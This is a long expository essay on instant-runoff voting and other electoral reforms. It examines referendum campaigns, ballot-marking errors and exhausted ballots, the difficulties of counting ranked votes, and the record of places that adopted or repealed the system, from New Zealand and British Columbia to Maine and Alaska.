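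The No campaign told voters on its website that "AV is complex and unfair". It pointed out that only Fiji, Australia and Papua New Guinea used the system, and that a candidate who came second or third could win. Opponents campaigned on complexity even though IRV, as AV is also known, is one of the simpler alternatives to plurality. The argument for uniting behind IRV depends partly on that simplicity.

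Opponents also said that the change would cost more than £250 million, for voting machines and explaining the system to the public. Their campaign equated this with 2,503 doctors or 35,885 hip replacements. According to Qvortrup, the campaigners later admitted that they had more or less invented the figure. Australia counts its ranked ballots for the House of Representatives by hand. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that the referendum itself cost £75 million, less than the £100 million that opponents often quoted.

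Supporters responded angrily, and Chris Huhne, a Liberal Democrat minister, threatened legal action. Qvortrup thinks this response was a mistake because it kept everyone talking about money. The Yes campaign's slogan was that IRV would make MPs work harder, but the campaign didn't explain much about how.

In May 2010 Yes led by 59% to 32%. By March 2011 the two sides were almost level, with 30% undecided. A month later No led by 53% to 39% and only 9% were undecided. No had gained 23 points since March and Yes had gained 6. These are averages of polls by different firms, so the exact figures don't mean much, but undecided voters clearly moved mostly to No. Either status quo bias or an effective negative campaign could explain this shift.

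Money probably made less difference. *Did money buy the electoral reform referendum?* gives spending totals of about £3.5 million for No and £2.2 million for Yes, or 1.6 to 1. No won the vote by 2.1 to 1, so the two sides' spending did not match their shares of the vote, although the paper says it did. Qvortrup adds that the Yes side had reportedly outspent its opponents three to one in December.

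A new voting system gives opponents several things to object to, because it changes the ballot, the count and sometimes the districts. *All or Nothing* reports a survey experiment on 2022 ballot measures that each combined several provisions. Voters gave more weight to the provisions they disliked than to those they liked, especially on the measure that was most complex and least polarized. Voting reform is also complex, and many people have no settled view of it, so one unpopular detail may greatly reduce support.

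### Nine votes on electoral reform

If complexity were the main obstacle, simple proposals should do better than complicated ones. The table shows the share of voters who supported change in nine votes. In three of them, voters decided separately whether to change the system and which system to adopt.

| Vote | What voters could choose | For change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1992 | Change or not, and one of four systems | 84.7% | Second vote on the favorite |
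| New Zealand, 1993 | Mixed-member proportional or plurality | 53.9% | Adopted |
| British Columbia, 2005 | Single transferable vote, yes or no | 57.7% | Fell short of 60% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Single transferable vote or plurality | 39.1% | Rejected |
| British Columbia, 2018 | Proportional or not, and one of three systems | 38.7% | Rejected |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | IRV, yes or no | 32.1% | Rejected |
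| Seattle, 2022 | Change or not, and IRV or approval voting | 50.95% | IRV adopted for primaries |
| Lane County, Oregon, 2018 | STAR, yes or no | 47.6% | Rejected |
| Eugene, Oregon, 2024 | STAR, yes or no | About a third | Rejected |

**New Zealand** had the most complicated ballot in the table and the biggest majority for change. In 1978 and 1981 the Labour Party won the most votes but the National Party won a majority of the seats. In 1986 a royal commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), a version of the German system of extra seats. Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local member and one for a party.

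In New Zealand's 1992 referendum, 84.7% voted to change the voting system. A separate question offered four replacements. MMP got 70.5%, the single transferable vote 17.4%, and IRV, listed as "preferential voting", only 6.6%. IRV was easier to explain than MMP, and Australia had used it for more than 70 years. But a commission that had spent more than a year on the question had recommended MMP. Its endorsement made MMP the focal point, and most voters did not have to compare the systems themselves.

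MMP then faced plurality in a binding vote in 1993 and won by only 54% to 46%. Qvortrup attributes the narrower margin to a change of subject. In 1992 reformers could talk about what was wrong with plurality, but in 1993 their opponents talked about the economy and how markets might react to MMP. Turnout also rose from 55% to 85% because the second vote coincided with a general election, so the two electorates were rather different. Even so, the gap of about 30 points between the two results suggests that many people who want change in general have doubts about any particular replacement.

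**British Columbia** tried something similar to a royal commission, but with ordinary people. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of 160 members, almost all of them chosen by lot, studied voting systems for most of a year and recommended the single transferable vote. The count is much more complicated than IRV's, because it elects several members per district and transfers surplus votes from winners as well as votes from losers. It still got 57.7% of the vote in 2005 and a majority in 77 of the province's 79 districts. The government had required 60%, so the proposal failed. (Qvortrup's table attributes the failure to low turnout, but Bowler and Donovan give the 60% rule.)

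Four years later the same proposal got 39.1%. It had not become more complicated, so something else must have reduced its support by more than 18 points. The assembly was no longer in the news. Voters now chose between the two systems by name, whereas in 2005 they had voted on whether to adopt the assembly's recommendation. The province also gave each side $500,000 to campaign, and opponents argued in television advertisements that the new system would remove local accountability.

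In a 2018 referendum, voters in British Columbia decided by mail whether to adopt proportional representation and which of three versions to use. Two of the three were not in use in any country, and the government left details such as district boundaries until after the vote. Opponents could ask what people were voting for, and proportional representation got 38.7% of the vote. Mixed-member proportional came first among the three versions with 41%, and the two untried systems got about 29% each.

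The 2018 result was almost the same as in 2009, when there was only one proposal, so if the menu of proposals reduced support, some other change must have made up for it. The parties had also taken sides by 2018, with the governing New Democrats and their Green allies supporting proportional representation and the opposition Liberals campaigning against it. Comparing 2005 with 2009 is more informative because the proposed system was the same, and it suggests that a trusted recommendation and weak opposition matter more than how simple the proposal is.

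The United Kingdom came closest to following the advice to unite behind IRV. The Liberal Democrats and the main reform groups wanted the single transferable vote, but they accepted IRV because it was the only change the Conservatives would allow a vote on when the two parties formed a government in 2010. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, had earlier called IRV a "miserable little compromise". In 1931 the Conservative politician Austen Chamberlain had similarly said that a proposal for the same system was "intensely disliked by its friends".

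The reformers were united behind a simple, well-tested option, and they lost by more than two to one. Only ten of the 440 voting areas voted Yes. One was Haringey in London, where Haringey Council's *Alternative Vote Referendum 2011* records 56.62% in favor. Clegg's unpopularity and Labour's divisions probably explain much of the defeat, and a more popular government might have done better with the same proposal. But unity also hurt the campaign, because people who had spent years arguing that IRV was not good enough had to persuade everyone else that it was worth the trouble.

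### Seattle, 2022

Seattle's vote is the closest test of the claim that IRV does better than a simpler but less famous rule. The city elected its mayor, city attorney and council through plurality primaries that sent the top two candidates to the general election. The group Seattle Approves collected enough signatures to put approval voting for these primaries on the ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1A and 1B*, the council then voted 7–2 to reject that initiative and offer voters a form of IRV as an alternative. The council's version would let voters rank up to five candidates, and the count would stop when two were left.

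Voters first decided whether to adopt either reform, and 50.95% said Yes (160,141 to 154,169). They then chose between the two reforms, whatever their first answer, and IRV beat approval voting with 75.77% of the vote (215,789 to 69,015).

More people chose IRV on the second question than voted for change on the first, so at least 55,648 of its supporters had not voted for change. Its 76% share shows a preference between two systems and is weak evidence of how many people wanted IRV. But IRV would have led without the opponents of change, because approval voting's supporters could have made up at most 43% of Yes voters.

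Approval voting looked simpler on the ballot. People could select as many candidates as they approved of, and the two with the most votes would advance. The description of IRV was longer and explained several rounds of elimination. Approval voting had also done well when its only opponent was plurality, winning 63.5% in Fargo and 68% in St. Louis. Yet IRV won by three to one, which suggests that ease of understanding was not what people mainly wanted.

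One explanation is that IRV was well known, and its supporters relied on this. Lisa Ayrault, the director of FairVote Washington, said that ranked-choice voting had a "proven track record of success", and the campaign called it the fastest-growing nonpartisan reform in the country. But the ballot used neither the term "ranked-choice voting" nor "approval voting", so people had to recognize the systems from their descriptions or from the campaign.

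Endorsements are at least as good an explanation. Voters could see on the ballot that the council and mayor had proposed IRV, while approval voting came from a petition. Ballotpedia lists 32 organizations in favor of IRV, including the League of Women Voters, the county Democrats, five local Democratic groups and several unions. Apart from the campaign itself, it lists only one for approval voting, the Center for Election Science. In a heavily Democratic city, those cues could have produced a large margin even if nobody had heard of either system. But IRV may have won so many endorsements because it was better known, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

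The campaigns' budgets could also have mattered, but about 73,400 people, a third of IRV's supporters, would have had to switch to approval voting to produce a tie. The British figures give little reason to think that spending alone changes so many votes.

Seattle's reformers disagreed about which system to adopt, but plurality still lost because the ballot asked separately whether to change the system and which replacement to use. Supporters of either replacement could vote for change without knowing which would win. Andrew Lewis, the council member who sponsored the resolution to put both on the ballot, had warned that otherwise people who preferred IRV would have to express this by voting No on approval voting. Even with separate questions, voters who would rather keep plurality than accept the other side's system could still vote against change. Change won by fewer than 6,000 votes, so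 a modest number of these voters could have reversed the result.

### STAR voting in Oregon

Voters in the part of Oregon where STAR originated have twice rejected it, with no rival reform on the ballot. In November 2018, 47.6% of voters in Lane County supported using it for county elections. In May 2024, voters in Eugene, the county's largest city, voted against it by about two to one.

The first result is surprisingly good for a system that no government had used. STAR did 15 points better than IRV had in the United Kingdom, but the electorates and campaigns were too different for the comparison to prove much. Complexity does not easily explain the second result, since STAR was no more complicated in 2024 than in 2018. Eugene voted during a primary, when turnout is usually lower, and the vote covered the city instead of the county, so the drop might reflect a different electorate, stronger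 opposition or both. STAR still lost after voters had six more years to become familiar with it, even as a single proposal with a committed local campaign.

How hard a system is to explain is a poor predictor of these results. Approval voting was the simplest system to reach a ballot and lost badly to IRV. IRV is simpler than the single transferable vote (STV), but it did much worse in the United Kingdom in 2011 than STV did in British Columbia in 2005. MMP won in New Zealand despite its two votes and its formula for extra seats. Voters in New Zealand and Seattle could rely on a commission's recommendation or on endorsements from people they knew, and Seattle voters could also look at IRV's record elsewhere. Reformers who want to beat plurality are probably better off proposing one system that voters have heard of and that someone they trust has recommended. IRV often fits that description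 in American cities. Where it doesn't, as in the United Kingdom in 2011, a simple count is unlikely to be enough for it to win.

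## What complexity does to ballots and counts

A complex voting rule can make it harder for voters to mark a ballot and decide how to vote, and for election officials to count the votes. A rule can be easy in one of these respects and hard in another.

### Marking the ballot

An American IRV ballot is usually a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank, and voters should fill in one bubble per column. An overvote is a mark for two or more candidates at the same rank or, on a plurality ballot, for too many candidates in a contest. A skipped ranking is a blank rank above one that the voter used, such as a blank second choice when the voter marked a first and a third. Overranking means marking one candidate at several ranks. Officials reject a ballot when a mistake like this stops them from counting it, either at the start of the count or after they have eliminated the voter's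 earlier choices.

Places treat skipped rankings differently. Alameda County in California, which includes Oakland, ignores them and moves the later choices up, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023). Alaska stops counting a ballot if the voter skipped two rankings in a row before the next candidate still in the race. *Counting by the Book* (2026) discusses two competing interpretations of how the state should handle skips. These rules change how many votes officials throw out. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) recommends a common set of rules and letting voters rank every candidate.

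Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley studied ballots from recent IRV elections in places including Alaska and San Francisco. In a typical race, nearly one voter in 20 made at least one mistake, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study: 1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting*. Officials rejected only 0.35% of ballots in the first round and 0.53% by the final round. Parry and Kidd's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* gives the study's figures for each type of mistake.

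| Mistake | Ballots containing it | Share of those that officials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overranking | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Skipped ranking | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Overvote | 0.6% | 65.8% |

Parry and Kidd, who teach mathematics and statistics at Utah Valley University, wrote their report to rebut the study. They say only overvotes should be classed as errors, since the count can skip a blank or repeated rank. That is a fair point about the count, and it explains why officials reject so few ballots. But a voter who marks the same candidate in every column may well think, wrongly, that the extra marks help.

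Knowing how much of this is due to IRV requires figures for other kinds of contest. Neely and McDaniel's *Overvoting and the Equality of Voice under Instant-Runoff Voting in San Francisco* compares the city's IRV elections from 2004 to 2011 with three other contests from 2010. The table shows how many ballots had overvotes.

| San Francisco contest | What voters could do | Overvotes |
|---|---|---|
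| US Senate, 2010 | Choose one of 6 | 0.09% |
| Judge, 2010 | Choose one of 2 | 0.13% |
| Mayor, 2007 (IRV) | Rank up to three of 12 | 0.33% |
| Mayor, 2011 (IRV) | Rank up to three of 16 | 0.56% |
| Board of Supervisors, 2010 (IRV) | Rank up to three of about 11 | 1.05% |
| Board of Education, 2010 | Choose up to three of 11 | 1.14% |

Overvotes were several times as common under IRV as in the contests where voters chose one candidate. The school board election, where voters could mark three names without ranking them, had about the same overvote rate as the IRV contests. Neely and McDaniel conclude that complicated ballots in general lead to overvotes.

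Errors at these rates rarely decide an election, but they can. In 2010, 21 candidates ran for one seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Malia Cohen won by 442 votes, fewer than the 605 ballots disqualified for overvotes.

The mistakes also fall unevenly. Overvotes were more likely in precincts with more Black residents in all ten sets of IRV results that Neely and McDaniel analyzed. They were more likely in precincts with more residents over 65 in seven of the ten, in more heavily Latino precincts in about half, and in poorer precincts in four. For the 2010 supervisor elections, Neely and McDaniel estimated that a ballot in an average precinct had a 0.6% chance of an overvote. With one standard deviation more candidates, Black residents and older residents, the estimated chance was 1.7%.

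The elections for judge and senator showed some of the same differences, with more overvotes in precincts with more Black and foreign-born residents. So IRV did not create the inequality, but a ballot on which everyone makes more mistakes increases it. The figures are for precincts, so they can't show which residents made the mistakes.

*More Choices, More Problems?* (Cormack 2023) compares voided ballots in New York City mayoral elections before and after the city adopted IRV. Across the city's 65 state assembly districts, officials voided an average of 1.4% of ballots in the 2013 general election and 1.8% in the 2017 Democratic primary, both under plurality, and 1.2% in the 2021 Democratic primary, the first under IRV. The drop may not be real, because the earlier figures include votes that went unrecorded due to any error, while the 2021 figure covers only overvotes. The 2021 records also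 leave out ballots with no valid vote in any IRV contest.

More worryingly, Cormack estimated that in 2021 a district at the 25th percentile for its share of college graduates would lose 1.5% of its ballots, against 0.9% for a district at the 75th. Cormack found no such link with education in 2013 or 2017. Parry and Kidd object that both earlier elections were lopsided, while more than a dozen candidates ran in 2021. Their objection is serious, because San Francisco races with more candidates also had more overvotes.

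Practice seems to reduce ballot errors. The follow-up study, *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026), reports that voided ballots became much less common between the 2021 and 2025 mayoral primaries. The link between voided ballots and education was weaker in 2025 but remained. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, a FairVote report by Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025), puts the median first-choice overvote rate at 0.2% in 2025, down from 0.5% in 2023. In races with the same number of candidates, the 2025 rates were about the same as in that year's choose-one primaries for judges.

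Voters say they have little trouble with ranked ballots. In a SurveyUSA poll after the 2025 primaries, 96% of New York voters said the ballot was simple to complete, and 81% said they understood IRV extremely or very well. Ballot records show that 78% ranked at least two candidates for mayor. In Washington, D.C., 64% did so in the 2026 Democratic primary for mayor, according to FairVote's *Analyzing Washington, DC's primary results*, and voters in Wards 7 and 8, the city's poorest, were the most likely to use all five rankings.

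People who say they understand a system may still be wrong about it. Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined more than 600,000 ballots from four local elections and found that between 5% and 12% of voters had listed the same candidate more than once. Some may have wanted to show strong support. The rate was lowest in San Francisco, where voters had used IRV for seven years, so experience may reduce this mistake, though it had not eliminated it there.

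### Exhausted ballots

Even a correctly marked IRV ballot can drop out of the count before the final round. This happens when every candidate the voter ranked has been eliminated, and the ballot is then called exhausted.

Burnett and Kogan's main finding is how often this happens. In the four elections they studied, voters could rank at most three candidates, and every winner finished with less than half of the valid ballots. The last column of the table below is 100% minus the two finalists' combined first-choice share.

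| Election | Candidates | Exhausted ballots | Winner's share of all valid ballots | First choice not a finalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 4 | 10.2% | 45.6% | 39% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 10 | 11.6% | 45.1% | 41% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 5 | 9.6% | 45.7% | 29% |
| San Francisco mayor, 2011 | 16 | 27.1% | 43.4% | 50% |

Part of the problem was the limit of three rankings. In San Francisco, 60% of the exhausted ballots ranked three different candidates, so many of those voters might have ranked a finalist if they had been allowed more rankings. But in Pierce County, Washington, where only four people ran, no ballot that ranked three candidates was exhausted, and 80% of the exhausted ballots named only one. Burnett and Kogan doubt that allowing more rankings would help much, because few voters know enough about the candidates to rank more than a handful.

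Later exhaustion rates vary widely. In Oakland's next mayoral election, in 2014, preliminary results showed 24.7% of ballots exhausted, while San Leandro's rate fell to 5.2%. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) analyzed 182 American elections and found that most of the flaws that theorists worry about were rare in practice, except for exhaustion, which often left the winner without a majority of all the ballots. But the New York City Board of Elections' *Official Ranked Choice Rounds* (2025) show that only 55,332 of 1,071,730 ballots (5.2%) in the Democratic primary for mayor were inactive by the final round. Zohran Mamdani won with 53.5% of all the ballots, including the inactive ones.

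The highest recent figure comes from Portland, Oregon, which elects three council members per district with the single transferable vote. *Simpler Than You Think* reports exhaustion as high as 47% by the final eliminations there. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) explains that this figure is not comparable with one from a mayoral election, because many of the exhausted ballots had already helped to elect someone. The missing rankings also could not easily have changed the result, because they would have had to put the fourth-placed candidate above all three winners.

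Supporters of IRV reply that plurality leaves even more voters without a say, because a plurality vote for a minor candidate also does nothing to decide between the top two. In Oakland, 41% of voters ranked someone other than the finalists first, but only 11.6% of ballots were exhausted, so ranking let roughly three-quarters of those voters take part in the final round. In New York's 2025 mayoral primary, ranking cut the share of voters without a say in the final round from 20% to 5%. Sightline (2018) estimated an average reduction in this share of 24 percentage points.

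A U.S. federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2011, when it ruled on a challenge to San Francisco's limit of three rankings. It held that officials do count exhausted ballots, but for losing candidates, so these ballots are "wasted" in the same sense as any vote for a loser. Plurality voters can also waste their votes in ways that a ranked ballot would prevent. Griffiths (2026), in *68,000 'Zombie Votes' Haunted Wisconsin's Democratic Primary*, reports that more than 68,000 people voted for candidates who had already dropped out.

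The comparison makes IRV look somewhat better than it should. Under plurality, many supporters of minor candidates would have switched to a front-runner, so probably fewer than 41% of Oakland's voters would have ended up without a say. In the cities Burnett and Kogan studied, IRV also replaced systems other than plurality, mostly a primary followed by a runoff between the top two candidates. A runoff gives everyone a second chance to vote, but many people don't take it. New York's 2013 runoff for public advocate cost $13 million, and only 7% of voters turned out.

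Ballot exhaustion is therefore a weak reason to prefer plurality, but it undermines the promise that IRV always produces a majority winner. It also gives losing candidates a reason to complain. In Oakland in 2010, Don Perata led the first round but lost to Jean Quan by fewer than 2,000 votes, while 13,800 ballots were exhausted. He refused to concede for several days.

### Deciding how to vote

Approval voting has the easiest ballot to mark. Overvotes are impossible because any combination of marks is valid, and Cormack suggests it to legislators partly for that reason. But where a voter should draw the line between approved and unapproved candidates depends on how other people will vote.

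Suppose a voter values candidate L at 10, C at 6 and R at 0. A common rule of thumb is to approve every candidate you value more than the average result you expect. If L has a 50% chance of winning and the others 25% each, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.5, so the voter should approve only L. If a new poll suggests that L and C each have a 30% chance and R has 40%, the average falls to 4.8, and the voter should approve C as well, even though their opinion of C hasn't changed.

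IRV requires voters to make more marks but think less about strategy. Ranking a lower choice can't hurt a higher one (the later-no-harm criterion), so voters can rank candidates in order of preference without looking at a poll. An honest ranking can backfire in a center squeeze, but simulations by Wolk and colleagues suggest that IRV voters usually lose very little by ignoring strategy.

Ranking requires knowing more about the candidates. In New York's 2025 primaries, an average of 52% of voters ranked more than one candidate in races with at least three. Among people who ranked only one candidate for mayor, 87% told SurveyUSA that they liked only that candidate. Hutchinson and Mohamud found that districts with less formal education ranked fewer candidates for mayor, but their ballots were more likely to include Mamdani or Andrew Cuomo, the two finalists. Those districts did not lose influence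 over the final round by ranking fewer candidates, though they might have if their voters had preferred less popular ones.

Bartola's *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*, written for FairVote, describes an online experiment in which about 6,000 people voted in a simulation of the 2020 presidential primaries in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. Each person completed two voting tasks with different ballots, which asked them to mark one candidate, rank the candidates or grade them. The more complicated ballots made people more likely to break at least one instruction, but no more likely to cast a vote that could not be counted. This fits real IRV elections, where mistakes are much more common than rejected ballots.

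The grading ballot resembles those used in score voting and STAR, so the experiment also gives some reason to think voters could handle those systems. But people taking an online survey have less at stake and fewer distractions than voters facing several contests on one ballot. Error rates also don't measure how hard people found it to decide, and deciding is the main difficulty with approval voting.

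### Adding up the votes

Under plurality, each precinct can count its own ballots and report one number per candidate. Anyone can add those numbers to get the result. Approval voting works the same way, except that a precinct's marks may add up to more than its number of voters. IRV doesn't work this way. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal are running for mayor in a city with two precincts of 100 voters each.

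| First choice, then second | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then anyone | 40 | 40 |
| Ben, then Ana | 5 | 13 |
| Ben, then Cal | 30 | 10 |
| Cal, then Ana | 15 | 20 |
| Cal, then Ben | 10 | 17 |

If each precinct ran its own IRV count, Ana would win in both. North would eliminate Cal, who has 25 first choices, and Ana would beat Ben by 55 to 45. South would eliminate Ben, who has 23, and Ana would beat Cal by 53 to 47. In the citywide count, though, Ana has 80 first choices, Cal 62 and Ben 58. Ben is eliminated, 18 of his ballots go to Ana and 40 to Cal, and Cal wins by 102 to 98.

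North's own count would never reach the 30 second choices for Cal on Ben's ballots, but those votes decide the election. A precinct can't know which second choices matter until it knows who has been eliminated citywide. Officials can either wait for the citywide totals and have precincts count again after each elimination, or collect the ballots, or a record of every ranking on them, in one place. With three candidates there are only nine possible rankings to report. With 11 candidates and five ranks, as in New York's 2025 primary for mayor, there are more than 64,000.

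The other ranked and scored systems are easier to add up than IRV. A Condorcet method needs only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate, or 110 numbers for 11 candidates. STAR needs those numbers and the 11 total scores. Condorcet methods may be harder to explain than IRV, but a precinct can report its Condorcet results on a single sheet of paper.

A central count can delay results. San Francisco's elections department renamed "instant-runoff voting" to "ranked-choice voting" before the first election so that people would not expect an instant result. In Alaska's November 2026 election, no candidate for governor, US Senate or US House had a majority in the early returns. Winger (2026), in *Ranked Choice Will Determine Winners in All Three Statewide Alaska Races*, noted that eliminations could not start until officials had received and counted all the ballots.

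IRV may not be the main cause of such delays. Former Alaska election officials blame laws and procedures older than IRV, according to *Alaska's Election Results Take Weeks. Ranked Choice Voting Isn't Why* (2026) from Independent Voter News, a site that favors electoral reform. But a count that is no slower can still be harder to follow. After Maine's June 2026 primaries, staff from several campaigns said that faster results or clearer communication would improve public trust (Kail, 2026, *Maine’s ranked-choice count faces debates over speed and communication*).

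A week after New York's first mayoral primary under IRV, in June 2021, the Board of Elections published an incorrect provisional count that showed Eric Adams's lead shrinking sharply. The count included about 940,000 in-person votes, although the board had reported about 800,000 on election night, according to CBSN's *Confusion reigns after New York City tries to release first ranked-choice tally*. The board withdrew the figures that evening. Fox News' *NYC mayoral primary in chaos after 135,000 pre-election test ballots counted* reports that staff had left about 135,000 test ballots in the system.

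Officials could make the same mistake in a plurality election. The Nation's *New York's Election Mess Is Not the Fault of Ranked-Choice Voting* blames the board, which had a long record of blunders. But the newspapers reported the error as part of the city's first experience of IRV, and a new system is likely to get the blame for whatever goes wrong the first time officials use it.

Alameda County's mistake had more to do with IRV itself. In November 2022 Nick Resnick, Pecolia Manigo and Mike Hutchinson ran for a seat on Oakland's school board. Some voters left the first column blank and started marking candidates in the second. Under the county's rules, those ballots should have counted for the next marked candidate from the first round, but because of a wrong software setting they counted for nobody in that round. Hutchinson was then eliminated, and the county certified Resnick as the winner.

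In late December, after a group that campaigns for IRV checked the ballot records, the county announced that Hutchinson had won. With the right setting, the count eliminated Manigo first, and Hutchinson beat Resnick. By then the county had certified the wrong winner, and Hutchinson had to go to court to get the seat.

A plurality or approval count needs no rule for skipped rankings, so this error could not have happened in one. Voters also could not simply add up precinct results to notice the error. Outsiders found it only because the county had published its ballot records and they had the software and patience to recount them.

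IRV's fame and its simplicity are therefore separate reasons for reformers to unite behind it, and simplicity is a weaker reason than it looks. Approval ballots are easier to mark and count, although voters face a harder choice. Familiarity may make up for some of IRV's difficulty, since New Yorkers made fewer mistakes in 2025 than in 2021. But even when voters know IRV well, officials can't get the result by adding up precinct totals, and a city that adopts it needs software, published ballot records and people able to check them.

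## Where instant-runoff voting was adopted, kept and repealed

The argument for uniting behind IRV depends on two assumptions, that each adoption makes the next one easier and that places keep IRV once they adopt it. American cities have tested both assumptions for more than 20 years, and states have for ten.

### Local adoptions and repeals by year

The table lists cities and counties by the year they adopted IRV for at least some of their own offices. It leaves out Utah's pilot program, places that use only the multi-winner form, and votes that never took effect. It may miss a few small towns.

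| Years | Adoptions | Places that adopted IRV | Places that dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 4 | San Leandro (2000), Basalt and San Francisco (2002), Berkeley (2004) | None |
| 2005–2009 | 9 | Burlington and Takoma Park (2005), Minneapolis, Oakland and Pierce County (2006), Aspen (2007), Santa Fe and Telluride (2008), St. Paul (2009) | Pierce County (2009) |
| 2010–2014 | 1 | Portland, Maine (2010) | Aspen and Burlington (2010) |
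| 2015–2019 | 5 | Benton County (2016), Las Cruces and St. Louis Park (2018), Easthampton and New York City (2019) | None |
| 2020–2024 | 17 | Bloomington, Boulder, Eureka, Minnetonka and Palm Desert (2020), Broomfield, Westbrook and, for the second time, Burlington (2021), Arlington County, Corvallis, Fort Collins, Multnomah County, Ojai, Portland (Oregon) and Seattle (2022), Oak Park and Washington, D.C. (2024) | Telluride (2023) |
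| 2025–2026 | 3 | Skokie (2025), Irvine and Longmont (2026) | None |

Places adopted IRV in two waves. Nine adopted it between 2005 and 2009, but three of them had repealed it by the end of 2010, and only one new place adopted it before 2016. The second wave peaked in 2022 with seven adoptions. Only five places have adopted it in the four years since.

*A big night for ranked choice voting*, by FairVote's president (Sumpter, 2026), counts ten cities using instant-runoff voting in 2016 and more than 50 cities, counties and states in 2026, home to over 17 million people. The later count includes places that use the multi-winner form of ranked-choice voting.

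Places that adopt IRV tend to be near each other. Four of the first seven were around San Francisco Bay or in Minnesota's Twin Cities, and more places in both areas adopted it later. A nearby example may make IRV seem less strange, but neighboring cities also share voters, activists and politics, which could explain the pattern too.

Five Michigan cities have voted for IRV, but state election law stops them from using it. A court nullified a 2022 vote in Evanston, Illinois, in which 82% had supported IRV. Utah let cities try IRV from 2019 to 2025, and more than 20 did, according to an essay in Blaze Media (2026) by Harry Roth of the Stop RCV Coalition, which campaigns against IRV. Several dropped out early, and the program expired on January 1, 2026, without leading to a permanent law.

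### Burlington, Pierce County and the early repeals

Burlington, Vermont, adopted IRV for mayoral elections in March 2005 with 64% of the vote. In the 2009 race the Republican Kurt Wright led on first choices, but the Progressive Bob Kiss won in the third round. The count had already eliminated the Democrat Andy Montroll, whom a majority preferred to either finalist. Late that year several Democrats who had backed Wright led a petition drive to force a vote on IRV, and in March 2010 voters repealed it by 52% to 48%.

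Voting theorists often cite Burlington against IRV, but the complaint of the people who led the repeal there was closer to a defense of plurality voting. They had supported the candidate with the most first choices, and a Condorcet method would also have disappointed them, by electing Montroll.

Burlington voters brought IRV back after 11 years without it. In March 2021, 64% voted to restore it for city council elections, the same share that had originally adopted it, and in March 2023, 64% voted to extend it to the mayor and other offices. IRV's best-known failure evidently did not discredit it there permanently.

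Pierce County, Washington, which includes Tacoma, adopted IRV for most county offices in November 2006 with 53% of the vote. A year later, 67% voted to keep the 2008 start date. The county held seven IRV elections in November 2008, amid complaints about cost and voter confusion. It held one more in November 2009, and on the same day voters repealed the system.

Aspen, Colorado, used IRV only once, in May 2009. The city had devised its own method for filling two council seats, with a separate ranked count for each. The results were close, and residents argued about how to audit them and whether an ordinary runoff would have given people more time to compare the finalists. Voters rejected an advisory measure to keep IRV that year, and in 2010 they brought back runoffs.

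In an older case resembling Burlington's, Ann Arbor, Michigan, adopted IRV in 1974 after the Human Rights Party, a small local left-wing party, proposed it. In the 1975 mayoral election the Republican incumbent led the Democrat Albert Wheeler by 49% to 40% in first choices, but Wheeler won on second choices from Human Rights Party voters. The incumbent sued and lost. A year later 62% of voters chose to repeal IRV.

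All four repeals came within four years of the place's first IRV election, and two followed elections whose winners had trailed on first choices. People seem most likely to blame a voting system for a result they dislike when the system is new. But Telluride, Colorado, used IRV again for its next mayoral race after Sean Murphy came from behind to win in 2015. Voters there had approved IRV for only three mayoral elections, and the council let it lapse.

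Since 2010, no place in the table has repealed IRV by popular vote. Bloomington, Minnesota, adopted it in 2020 with 51% of the vote, and voters rejected a repeal in 2024. American cities have a worse record with the multi-winner form. Five Ohio cities, including Cincinnati and Cleveland, adopted it between 1915 and 1935, and all had abandoned it by 1960.

### Maine, 2016 to 2026

Maine became the first state to adopt IRV for most of its major elections when 52.1% of voters approved an initiative in November 2016. The initiative covered primaries and general elections for governor, the legislature and Congress. In May 2017 Maine's highest court said that the state constitution lets candidates for state office win general elections with a plurality, so IRV could apply only to federal elections and to primaries.

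In October 2017 the Maine legislature voted to delay the whole system until 2021 and then repeal it unless the state had amended its constitution. Supporters of IRV responded with a "people's veto", a petition that suspends a new law until voters decide on it. The petition succeeded, so Mainers first used IRV in the June 2018 primaries. On the same ballot, 53.9% voted to block the delay, slightly more than had voted for IRV in 2016.

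That November, Republican congressman Bruce Poliquin led the first round in Maine's 2nd District by 2,171 votes. After officials transferred the ballots cast for two independents, the Democrat Jared Golden won by 3,509. Poliquin asked a federal court to declare IRV unconstitutional, but the judge rejected all his arguments. In 2019 the legislature extended IRV to presidential elections. The state Republican Party tried to block the extension with a people's veto of its own, but the secretary of state threw out enough signatures to keep it off the ballot, and Maine's highest court upheld the decision.

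IRV survived in Maine even though a candidate there won after trailing in first-choice votes, as had happened in Ann Arbor and Burlington before those cities repealed it. Opponents in Maine mostly fought IRV in court or in the legislature, and the one time they forced supporters to go back to the voters, the voters sided with IRV.

The constitutional problem remains. Roth reports that in March 2026 the court struck down a bill to extend IRV. Mainers can therefore rank candidates for the US Senate in November but must choose one for governor. Maine shows reformers elsewhere that winning over voters may not be enough when a state constitution was written for plurality voting.

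### Alaska, 2002 to 2026

Alaskans first voted on adopting IRV in 2002, when 36.3% supported it. In 2020 they approved a broader package by 50.55% to 49.45%. The package replaced party primaries with one primary open to all candidates, in which each voter picks one candidate and the top four advance to an IRV general election. It also required campaigns to disclose the sources of contributions over $2,000. Alaska first used the system in 2022, when the Democrat Mary Peltola won a special election for the US House although a majority preferred one of the Republicans, Nick Begich, to her.

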